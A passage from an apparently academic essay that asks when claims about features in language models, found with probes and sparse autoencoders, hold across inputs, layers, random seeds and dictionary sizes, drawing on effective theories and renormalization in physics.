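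We should not expect the vector itself to stay the same under all of these. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and the third is zero on every input in $D$. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then give every one of these activations the same score, so no measurement on $D$ gives us a reason to prefer either. But on an input outside $D$ with the activation (1, 0, −1), the scores are 1 and −4. Many researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues, add a penalty for large weights, which would select (1, 0, 0). The penalty would select this direction because it is the shorter vector, which is not evidence about the network. The invariance condition supports belief in the scores on $D$ more than belief in the exact direction.

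Lampinen and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They repeated the experiment with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction along which the two answers to a question get consistent, opposite scores. Of 100 runs, 70 classified at least 90% of the held-out general questions correctly. So a quite different method usually agreed with logistic regression on questions without an earlier conversation, though they needed the labels to decide which 30 runs to discard, which weakens this evidence. After long conversations, the 70 remaining directions often did worse than chance even on general questions, which logistic regression still handled well.

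The invariance condition would be empty if we could add a gap to the schema whenever a claim failed. Suppose an SAE has an entry for sarcasm, but nothing similar appears when we train the SAE again with another seed. We could say that the entry represents sarcasm relative to the first seed. That might be true, but it would be a fact about the SAE, not the model, so the schema must not have a gap for the seed. It does have one for the scale of description, because a coarse and a fine description of the same network can both be right.

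SAEs often fail this test, since training them with different seeds or dictionary sizes can produce different entries. When physicists change the cutoff, they can use the renormalization group to calculate how the constants must change. There is no comparable rule for calculating the entries of a large dictionary from those of a small one, so it is harder to tell whether two SAEs describe the same features at different scales or different features.

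### Existence and entitlement

"Relative to a regime" can mean two things. On the existence reading, the feature exists only within the regime. On the entitlement reading, our evidence justifies saying that the feature exists within the regime. The feature may exist elsewhere too, but our evidence doesn't justify saying so.

Philosophers of physics have defended both kinds of view. Ladyman and Lorenzetti defend scale relativity, which is a view about what exists. McKenzie, in *On The Prospects of an Effective Metaphysics*, describes a related theme in Ladyman and Ross's 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, that philosophers should accept the objects of effective theories as real even though they are not fundamental. Chen's agnosticism about what happens at higher energies is a view about what we are entitled to believe.

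The existence reading may sound absurd when applied to features, because the direction $v$ is a list of numbers, and we can compute a score by taking its dot product with any activation at the right layer, whatever the input. But the relation between the score and the property can change when a conversation changes topic. Similarly, mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the column in a mercury thermometer still has a length at −50 °C, but the length no longer indicates the temperature.

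So whether a direction represents a property is relative to a regime. If $v$ does not represent factuality on certain inputs, then there is no factuality feature along $v$ on those inputs, although the vector is still there. This version of the existence reading follows from counting the property, as well as the direction, as part of the feature. It does not require the more controversial thesis that existence in general is relative to a scale.

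The appropriate reading depends on why the regime ends where it does. Lampinen and colleagues used only English questions, so we have no evidence about Swahili and should suspend judgement about it, as the entitlement reading recommends. But they did test questions about a conversation's own topic after the model had apparently played a role in that conversation, and there the scores reversed. Suspending judgement would be too cautious here, because we have good evidence that $v$ does not represent factuality on those inputs.

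We could also respond to a reversal by changing the property and leaving the inputs alone. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit the idea that the model plays a role and its representations adapt to that role. Perhaps $v$ represents what the current character would treat as true. A single claim might then cover both ordinary questions and role-play. For an effective realist, this would be like replacing an effective theory with one with a larger domain. The old claim would remain accurate within its regime, because a model that is not playing an unusual character usually treats factual answers as true.

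*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that it also exceeds the evidence to assume that a mechanism inside a model exists in whatever the model is about. A network that predicts protein structure might represent a chemical regularity that real proteins do not have. The schema describes only the network, so the paper advises treating a claim about proteins as a hypothesis for biologists to test independently.

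### Renormalization as a programme for interpretability

Some researchers want to take more from physics than a philosophical attitude. A group that includes several physicists began promoting renormalization to AI safety researchers in 2025. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, developed the idea into a research agenda. They think that renormalization suggests useful questions and could lead to better tools, but they do not defend realism or argue that neural networks are renormalizable in physicists' strict sense.

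Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two processes. In implicit renormalization, the network itself discards detail. Their clearest example is diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At high noise levels only the overall composition is discernible, and textures and edges appear later, so the noise level acts as a scale. In explicit renormalization, a researcher's tool discards the detail. For example, enlarging an SAE might split an entry for scientists into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues argue that a tool's resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned. They don't regard the size of an SAE as the right scale in itself, and they hope to discover which scales are natural for a network.

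A method of the kind they want would start from a set of features, a cutoff, and one or more quantities to preserve, such as performance on a task, each with an error budget. It would return a smaller set of features, a ranking of their importance and a limit on how much the neglected ones can matter. The last of these is the most ambitious. In symbols, if $X$ is the quantity to preserve and $h$ is the activation, they want to be able to show that

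$$|X(h+\delta) - X(h)| \le \varepsilon$$

for every possible change $\delta$ confined to the neglected directions. They call this property separation of scales.

In a simple formula, it is easy to bound the effect of neglecting a component. Suppose $X = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.01h_3$ and we neglect $h_3$. If $h_3$ never changes by more than 3, it never changes $X$ by more than 0.03. But suppose a later layer outputs "yes" when $X$ is above zero and "no" otherwise. If $X$ is 0.02, a change of −0.03 turns the output into "no". Greenspan and colleagues list a problem of this kind among the ways their programme could fail. Physicists call a component dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks as the description gets coarser but still has a decisive effect on the large-scale result.

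As part of the agenda, Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model of renormalization and a general tool for extracting features, but leave the development of both to future work. The toy model would be a small artificial system in which researchers know the true hierarchy of features and can study how a network learns it. The tool would extract features from real models at several scales, whereas SAEs extract them at one.

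Of the existing results they review, one of the closest to physics is a 2025 paper by Jessica Howard, Ro Jefferson and colleagues on extremely wide networks. As the width of a network approaches infinity, its behaviour becomes much simpler, and we can treat the function it has to learn as a sum of fixed patterns called modes. Each mode has a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network favours that pattern before training. In a standard approximation, a network that sees $n$ examples with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ learns a fraction of each mode equal to

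$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2/n}$$

With 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the network learns 99% of a mode whose $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only 1% of a mode whose $\lambda$ is 0.00001. Howard and colleagues remove the unlearnable modes in small steps and adjust the noise variance at each step to compensate, much as a physicist changes the constants after lowering a cutoff. The procedure stops at the first mode that the network can learn. Greenspan and colleagues report that the procedure predicts the power law that the error follows on many real datasets.

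This example has nearly everything one could ask of an effective theory. Eigenvalues order the modes, the data determine the cutoff, and the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\sigma^2/n$ shows how safely we can ignore a mode. However, in the infinite-width limit, the modes are fixed before training starts and the network does not develop new features. The analogy with physics is therefore closest for networks that lack the learned features interpretability researchers want to explain.

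The other results are further from large language models or from physics. In one, researchers pruned a small autoencoder by removing the combinations of weights that the data barely constrain. In another, they described images of handwritten digits by the correlations between points, and correlations among at most three points were enough to generate images that a classifier could recognize. Greenspan and colleagues also cite Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The small dictionaries learn coarse features, and the larger ones add finer features. This suggests that networks organize features from coarse to fine, but it does not establish a limit on what the neglected features can do. None of the results they cite establishes such a limit for a large language model.

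The claim about factuality is less demanding than what Greenspan and colleagues want. It allows errors on 10% of answers and does not specify which ones, so it could be true even if the probe failed on every question about, say, electricity. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe another programme inspired by physics that accepts this limitation. They aim to predict average behaviour accurately, not to guarantee anything about the worst case. They also want the theory to be explicit about where it fails, and note that physicists teach a theory's limits along with the theory itself.

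### Where the analogy with physics breaks down

An effective realist about features can borrow the idea of a limited domain from physics, but little of what makes it so powerful there. A domain in particle physics is usually a range on a single ordered scale. If a theory is valid up to some energy, an experiment at a tenth of that energy is well inside the domain, unless it falls below a lower boundary where another description takes over.

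Some of a regime's conditions have no order. We can order layers by depth and dictionaries by size, but we can't rank French legal documents above or below Python code. If a feature claim holds for both, we can't infer that it also holds for Python code with French comments. Greenspan and colleagues consider several candidates for a scale in networks, including the length of text, the noise level and the eigenvalues of modes. They think that a single natural scale, if there is one, is probably a combination of these.

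More importantly, we know of no small number we can use to estimate the size of the error. In Fermi's theory of beta decay, that number is the ratio of the decay's energy to the W boson's rest energy. For features, the obvious candidate is some measure of how far an input is from those used to fit the probe. The length of the preceding text does not work as this measure. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals after role-play conversations, but very little change after a science-fiction story for which they had requested ten pages.

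Small differences in activations may still have large effects. If each layer doubled a difference, it would be about a million times larger after 20 layers. Differences usually grow much less than this in real networks, but that tendency doesn't give us an upper bound. In physics, decoupling works partly because interactions are mostly local and effects from very short distances fade in a predictable way. In a transformer, the computation at each token can use information from any earlier token, and Greenspan and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out what "nearby" means.

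A major reason to treat quantum field theories as effective is that nobody knows what happens at much higher energies. But anyone with a copy of a neural network can look up all its weights and calculate every activation. As Simon and colleagues put it, the central obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity. So ignorance of a finer description cannot be the reason to be an effective realist about features.

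This objection is weaker than it looks, because physicists also use effective theories when they know the finer description. We know that copper consists of atoms and still use the heat formula. Porter Williams's case for hadrons rests on what they explain, not on ignorance of quarks. Similarly, an effective realist can say that features explain a network's behaviour in a way that billions of multiplications do not. Access to the finer description is also an advantage, because it lets us replace an activation with an SAE's approximation and measure how much the network's output changes. Particle physicists cannot run an experiment far above the energies of their accelerators.

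Our knowledge of a network is still incomplete in one sense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of only ten tokens. We can calculate what the network does with any one of them, but not with all of them. Untested inputs therefore play a role similar to that of high energies in physics, where a claim that has succeeded so far may fail. But we have no counterpart to decoupling that would let us conclude that failures on untested inputs do not matter for the inputs we have tested.

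### Domains without an energy scale

One reply is that all this holds effective realism about features to too high a standard, because a domain of validity need not be a range of energies. In *Scientific Theory and Possibility*, Baron, Le Bihan and Read use "effective" in a broader sense that applies to every well-confirmed theory. They define an effective law as a regularity that holds in a specific domain and breaks down in another specified domain, and they identify a domain by the conditions that hold in it. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, applies where gravity is weak and everything moves slowly compared with light, and neither condition is an energy scale. They also expect the idea to work in biology. Effective realists have already extended their view similarly. Ladyman and Lorenzetti discuss a version by Fraser and Vickers for non-relativistic quantum mechanics, which is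 supposed to be compatible with all the main realist interpretations of that theory.

Feature claims fit part of this definition well. Baron and colleagues hold that universal laws, together with the conditions in a domain, make an effective law true there. In the same way, a network's weights and a range of inputs determine whether a feature claim is true. But the definition also requires a specified domain where the law breaks down. The factuality claim has one because Lampinen and colleagues looked for it. Someone who labels an SAE entry after reading the texts that activate it most strongly usually doesn't know where the label stops being accurate.

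The reply does not solve the problem of the missing small number. Each of Newton's conditions comes with a number that measures how nearly it is satisfied. For example, the Earth moves around the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the corrections are roughly the square of that, or one part in a hundred million. But some useful laws have no such number. Baron and colleagues mention the law that a metal rod expands by a certain amount when heated, which applies only if nothing else, such as someone hammering on the rod, interferes. No single number measures the absence of interference, but engineers know most of the things that can interfere and can check for them.

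A feature claim is more like this law than like a quantum field theory. We can have good reasons to believe it, but they have to come from trying many inputs and learning what interferes, because we cannot calculate the claim's limits from the claim itself. The broader definition also doesn't settle whether we should be realists. Baron and colleagues ask which possibilities scientific theories should lead us to believe in, and they describe their project as only tangentially related to the debate about effective field theories and realism. An instrumentalist could accept everything they say about domains and still regard features as only good tools within those domains.

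## Dependence on the layer and on the scale of description

Two conditions in a feature claim, the layer and the scale of description, are unusually easy to vary. A researcher can keep the model and inputs fixed and either fit the same kind of explainer at another layer or train a larger dictionary at the same layer. Several groups have done this since 2024, which gives some evidence of how much feature claims depend on each condition.

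### The same vector at different depths

We can calculate a score along the same direction at every layer, but its meaning depends on what earlier layers have added along that direction and on how later layers use it. This is clearest when we compare the two ends of a network. A transformer takes each token's starting list of numbers from a table called the embedding. After the last layer, it uses another table, the unembedding, to turn the activation into a score for each possible next token. Suppose the embedding of "ice" is (1, 0), and the unembedding takes the first number in the list as the score for "cream". Then the direction (1, 0) means that the current word is "ice" when it appears at the start of the network, but that the next word is probably "cream" when it appears at the end.

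*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares SAE entries with the model's input and output embedding tables. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, many entries respond to a coherent group of input tokens, such as variants of one word. Such entries are a negligible share of the dictionary after the first third of the network. Entries that raise the scores of a coherent group of output tokens are almost absent at first but make up more than half of the dictionary at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same table for input and output, both kinds of entry are common near the start and the end and rarer in the middle.

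The effects of removing a feature also depend on the layer. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied SAE entries that respond to a single word and its variants. Removing such an entry in an early layer mainly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly. So even if a direction kept its meaning in every layer, a claim about its effects would still have to specify a layer.

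### How far features persist

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the activations from every layer of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. They found that an entry was often active at only one layer for a given token, though the layer could differ from token to token. They had expected a feature to appear at some layer and remain, because additions to the residual stream last unless a later layer cancels them.

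They measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer in proportion to how active the entry is there. If an entry is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 4 on another, the variance is 0 for each token alone but 1 for the two together. In the models they studied, an entry's variance over many tokens averaged 54–88% of the variance for all entries together. Its variance within a single token was about 1–10% of its variance over many tokens.

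One possible explanation is that the residual stream's coordinates drift, so that the same property lies along a slightly different direction at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using transformations learned by other researchers to bring every layer's activations closer to the final layer's coordinates. Entries then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. Another possibility is that a property persists but is left out of the SAE's description. Their SAEs used only 32 entries for each activation, so newly written properties could displace older ones.

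Cho and colleagues instead compared separate SAEs at neighbouring layers. They measured the cosine of the angle between two entries' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted 0.3 or higher as a close match. The table shows how many entries had no close match at the next layer.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
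| layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| later steps | 30–40% | under 5% |

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, so this is a lenient test. That makes the break after layer 0 more striking and the persistence in later layers less striking. Still, the most persistent pairs tended to have similar automatically generated descriptions, which suggests that the paired features had kept their meaning.

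The Gemma figures may also overstate persistence because they come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) learned this from the team at DeepMind and reported it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Two dictionaries that start out alike may end up alike partly for that reason. *Mechanistic Permutability*, a 2024 paper on matching features across layers, also used Gemma SAEs and reported good matches, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depend on the shared seed. Nobody seems to have repeated the Gemma comparison with different seeds.

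The matching method also affects which features seem to persist across layers. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compared several methods on pairs of layers as far apart as the first and the last. Its own method found substantially more pairs of features that a language model judged to be similar. Some features that seem to disappear between layers may therefore only have changed direction.

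### Dictionaries that cover several layers

A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers at once, computes a single set of coefficients, and uses them to reconstruct each layer's activations. Each dictionary entry has a separate direction for each layer, so, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, one entry can capture a pattern that persists or varies across the network.

Researchers had judged how widely a crosscoder entry is spread by the lengths of its directions at the different layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, showed that this is misleading. They blanked out one layer at a time in the crosscoder's input and measured the average relative change $S_\ell$ in an entry's coefficient. They then calculated

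$$\text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}$$

Dividing the sum of the sensitivities at all layers by the largest sensitivity gives a measure of how many layers matter. It is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if eight layers matter equally. For example, sensitivities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 at three layers and 0 at the other five give 1.6/0.8 = 2. In crosscoders covering eight layers, the average was about 2. Using the lengths of the directions instead of the sensitivities gave an average of over 7.

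A feature can have a low value even when all eight layers carry the same information, because a crosscoder can read it from any of them and ignore the rest. Demou and colleagues therefore built a variant that links an entry's directions at different layers. It also randomly blanks out 5% of the layer inputs during training, which penalizes entries that rely on one layer. This variant roughly doubled the average value. An entry for American states and cities reached 6.9, while one for digits stayed at 1.0.

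The average partly reflects the pressure they applied in training. But an entry can learn to read a property from seven layers only if those layers carry it, so the place-name entry is good evidence that some properties are available throughout the middle of a network. The results for cross-layer transcoders are harder to interpret. These tools read from one layer and predict what the feedforward parts of that layer and later ones will add to the stream. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that entries that didn't correspond to a single neuron generally had over 80% of the length of their output directions in later layers. Given the crosscoder result, we should be wary of inferring from lengths alone that a feature has most of its effect in later layers.

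### Does persistence refute relativity to a layer?

If a feature persists from layer 5 to layer 20, we can replace the single layer in the claim with a range. The new claim is stronger, because a test at layer 12 could refute it. This is no more a problem for effective realism than finding that a physical theory works at higher energies than expected. The break after layer 0 and the different roles of early and late entries in Llama 3.1 suggest that we can't ignore the layer when describing features. If most features kept their direction and meaning from the first layer to the last, we could leave the layer out in practice, though claims about features would still be relative to it.

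A crosscoder entry requires a larger change to the schema, because the single direction $v$ must become a list of directions, one for each layer. The claim is then that each direction represents the property at its own layer, and that the network carries one property through all the layers. The second part needs separate evidence. For example, we could remove the feature at layer 5 and check whether it also disappears at layer 20.

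A feature might also be spread over layers so that no single layer's output reveals it. Suppose one layer adds $x + n$ along some direction and the next adds $-n$ along the same direction, where $n$ is large and unrelated to $x$. We can learn little about $x$ from either output alone, but the running total after both layers contains exactly $x$. This generalizes because each layer of a transformer takes as input only the running totals left by the previous layer, one for each token. If layer 20 uses something that layer 5 computed, that information must be in the running totals at every layer in between, although it may change direction, move to another token or take a form that no linear probe can read. So features spread over several layers give us a reason to widen the regime or look for a different kind of readout, but not to give up relativity to a layer.

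### Changing only the seed

Under the invariance condition, a feature claim must not depend on the seed that sets the random starting point for training. The factuality probe meets this requirement because it is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single best solution regardless of where fitting starts. An SAE's loss has many local minima, and the starting point can determine which one training reaches.

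Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 entries, on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each entry of one SAE with exactly one entry of the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the directions the decoder writes and once for the directions the encoder uses to compute how active each entry is. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

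Comparing more seeds reduces the share of unmatched entries only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the closest entry in another SAE responded to fragments of longer words. An entry with a convincing label may therefore not appear in an SAE trained with a different seed.

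Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, an entry had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were half as large as those for Pythia, and they compared only decoder directions. These two choices probably explain part of the difference. Most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The stable entries affected the model's predictions much more. Removing them did more harm than removing four times as many unstable entries, a ratio chosen to make up for the unstable ones being active less often.

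The unstable entries were not pure noise. Together, they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, and the SAEs seemed to differ mainly in how they divided it up. Consider the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and compare them with these three directions:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \quad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

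Each set consists of three perpendicular directions that span three-dimensional space. But the cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is never higher than 2/3, so no two directions match by the usual threshold of 0.7. If the network does not favour either set, we can believe that it uses this space without believing in any of the six directions.

### Whether matched entries do the same thing

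Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two entries can have identical directions and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together. A better test than comparing directions would be whether two matched entries have the same effect on the network.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran such a test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds and sampled 128 entries from each, which gave 2,560 matched pairs. Li removed an entry's contribution from one layer, recorded how the network's output changed, and did the same for its match. A pair passed if

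$$\frac{\sum \lVert \text{second change} - \text{first change} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \text{first change} \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

A second change in the same direction as the first and half as large gives exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

The results varied a lot between settings, as the table shows. As a control, Li matched entries with SAEs whose directions were random. None of those 3,200 pairs passed in any setting, so the matched entries that do pass are very unlikely to be coincidences. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both decoder and encoder directions failed.

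| Source | Network and dictionary size | Criterion for a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, about 32,000 | encoder and decoder directions | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | encoder and decoder directions | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, about 16,000 | decoder directions | 75% on average |
| Li | DINOv2 layer 6, 6,144 | effect of removal | 12% |
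| Li | SigLIP layer 11, 6,144 | effect of removal | 41% |
| Li | DINOv2 layer 11, 3,072 | effect of removal | 70% |

If SAEs differed only in how they divide up a common region, we might expect several entries in one SAE to do together what a single entry does in another. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's contributions to the contribution of the original entry. Among the 544 to 2,048 pairs per setting that were not close matches, at most 11 passed this test, possibly because each SAE has its own encoder, so entries that span the same space can still be active on different inputs. Li studied image networks and Gerasimov and colleagues studied a language model, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but a common region is a weaker finding than a common set of features.

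An entry that appears with only one seed is like a mirror fermion, which depends on the physicist's choice of lattice method. We have no reason to attribute it to the network. Reappearing with other seeds is necessary for belief but not sufficient, because SAEs that differ only in their seed are trained under the same assumptions. Cho and colleagues found that those assumptions matter too. After they removed a single-word entry from an SAE in the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. Entries from two other families were harder to replace. Differences in the activation function did not explain this, so the likely cause is the rest of the training recipe.

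### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. To test whether a larger dictionary only describes the same features more finely, they inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller SAE's approximation of the activations improved.

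Some entries from the larger SAE improved the approximation when added to the smaller one, because they contained information that the smaller SAE lacked. The SAE with 1,536 entries had 657 without a close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other entries made the approximation worse, because they duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented. Leask and colleagues could swap these with the corresponding entries in the smaller SAE. In an example they take from earlier work, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

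Comparisons of this kind need to control for the seed, since two dictionaries of the same size can also differ when trained with different seeds. For the small GPT-2 dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose mention earlier findings that over 90% of entries in SAEs of this type reappear with another seed, so the seed is unlikely to explain why 657 of 1,536 entries had no counterpart. We should be less confident about larger dictionaries, because they also found that the overlap between seeds shrinks as dictionaries grow.

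Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate, which does not look like an increase in resolution. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might have six entries and describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger one might have nine entries, one for each combination. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the activation is their sum, the small SAE needs two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. An entry of length 1 for "blue square" needs a single coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, although the network has no separate feature for blue squares. Every seed could lead to the same nine entries, since the penalty is the same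 each time.

An entry can also change its meaning while keeping its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write texts similar to those that activate an entry, then measured the share of these texts on which the entry was active. This share fell on average as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million entries. One cause is absorption, in which a general entry is inactive when a more specific one is active. A large SAE's entry for mathematics may therefore represent only the mathematics not covered by more specific entries, such as one for algebra.

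### What would make dictionary size a scale

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, just as they choose the seed. An effective realist who dismisses entries that depend on the seed but accepts entries that depend on the size needs to justify treating them differently.

SAEs that differ only in their random seed are attempts at the same description of the network. If they produce different lists of features, we learn nothing about the network from the differences, except perhaps that no list fits it better than the others. SAEs of different sizes attempt different descriptions, and more than one can be right. For example, the fine and coarse descriptions of the striped rod do not compete, because we can calculate the coarse one from the fine one and show that both give the same heat flow.

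Without a calculation of this kind, we could excuse any entry's absence from another dictionary by saying that the entry exists only at its own scale. The renormalization group suggests that a rule for dictionaries should let us derive the entries of a smaller dictionary from a larger one, and work out when each of them is active. The rule should preserve the network's behaviour to within a stated error, and the result should not depend on the seed or on whether we shrink the dictionary in one step or several.

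Matryoshka SAEs connect their levels by making the small dictionary part of the large one. But the researcher chooses the sizes and imposes the nesting during training, so the connection could come from the SAE rather than from the network it describes. Leask and colleagues' swapping method connects separately trained SAEs. They used it to move gradually from 768 entries to 12,288, and on average the approximation improved at each step. However, the method needs both dictionaries to exist already, so it cannot predict what a smaller one will contain. It also depends on a similarity threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploring the data.

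Their other method, the meta-SAE, comes closer to a rule. It is an SAE trained on the directions in another SAE's dictionary instead of on a network's activations. Leask and colleagues took a dictionary of 49,152 entries and rewrote each as a sum of about four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein became a sum that included entries for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The new entries resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries trained directly on GPT-2. This gave them something like a coarse description from a fine one, without using the network's activations again.

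The resemblance is the best evidence we have that descriptions at different sizes are systematically related. But the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the original directions, and nobody has shown that the missing 45% is irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The meta-SAE also uses only the directions, so it does not determine which inputs should activate a coarse entry. And since it is itself an SAE, it could depend on its own seed.

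Suvorikova and colleagues offer a more precise way to describe how two dictionaries correspond. They give each entry a weight, the average square of its coefficient over some set of inputs. They then redistribute the weights of one dictionary to match those of the other in the way that minimizes a total penalty, which is lower for moves between entries that tend to be active together. Suppose that half of the weight of a base64 entry comes from letters, 30% from digits and 20% from encoded text, and that a larger dictionary has one entry for each. In this ideal case, the method sends exactly those shares of the weight to the three entries. It can represent absorption in a similar way.

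Like swapping, this method describes the relationship between two existing dictionaries and does not derive one from the other. Suvorikova and colleagues compared only SAEs of the same size with different seeds, so the method's use across sizes remains mostly theoretical. The shares also depend on the inputs. For five SAEs trained on a very small language model, the shares differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests. A rule that changes with the topic could still be useful, but we would have to specify the inputs before saying how two scales are related.

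None of these methods provides a rule relating dictionaries of different sizes, as the renormalization group relates descriptions of a quantum field at different scales. This is partly because their results also depend on the random seed used in training. Gerasimov and colleagues may have found a way around that. They collected entries from many runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it approximated the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Researchers could repeat this at several sizes and look for a rule relating the resulting dictionaries, which should depend less on the seed.

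In the meantime, an effective realist can still defend dependence on size for particular entries. The base64 example suggests a local rule: the coarse entry should be active exactly when at least one of the three finer ones is. We can test this on new inputs and with new seeds. If it holds, we have good reason to treat the coarse and fine entries as descriptions of the same thing, whatever happens in the rest of the dictionary. The "blue square" entry would follow a different rule and be active only when "blue" and "square" both are. Even if this rule holds perfectly, the combined entry may exist only because of the penalty. To rule that out, we would have to show that the network's response to blue squares differs from what we would predict from its responses to blue things and to squares.

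## Stating the inputs and interventions for which a feature claim holds

The schema for a feature claim has blanks for the inputs, $D$, and the interventions, $I$. A layer can be identified by its number, but there is no standard way to specify a range of texts or a range of changes to a network's activations. Researchers mostly use one of four methods, which the table illustrates with the factuality direction.

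| Method | Gap | Possible entry for the factuality direction |
|---|---|---|
| naming a dataset | $D$ | the general questions that Lampinen and colleagues held out for testing |
| stating a property of the inputs | $D$ | English yes/no questions about basic science, with no earlier conversation |
| bounding the statistics of activations | $D$ | inputs whose activations lie mostly along the 50 directions that were most active on the original questions |
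| bounding the interventions | $I$ | additions along the direction of up to two standard deviations of its natural scores |

### Datasets and properties

The simplest entry for $D$ is the name of a dataset. It is then clear which inputs count, and anyone who has the data can repeat the test. If the claim also covers the source the dataset was drawn from, we need a random sample from that source and a statistical estimate. Suppose a probe misclassifies 5 of 100 randomly chosen questions. Its error rate over the whole source is then probably between 2% and 11%, so this sample is not quite enough to establish a rate below 10%.

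We cannot tell from a dataset's name which of its characteristics matter to a feature claim, or whether the claim covers a question that a user has just typed.

A property such as "English yes/no questions about basic science" solves this last problem because we can check whether a new question has it, and we can write new examples designed to refute the claim. But we may choose a property that makes no difference to the network and overlook one that does. For example, we could not tell from ordinary questions whether the factuality direction tracked the facts or the answer that the model treats as correct. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that we cannot test whether sentiment and topic vary independently unless we observe cases in which one changes without the other. A useful entry for $D$ would therefore record both what all the inputs had in common and what varied independently in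 the tests.

### Extending a result to new inputs

Joshi and colleagues also ask what kind of evidence would justify a claim. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observational evidence, interventional evidence, and counterfactual evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
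|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | We can read refusal off this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | These changes affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new ways of tricking the model |
| On one prompt where the model complied, different activations would have made it refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The change would cause a refusal on other prompts |

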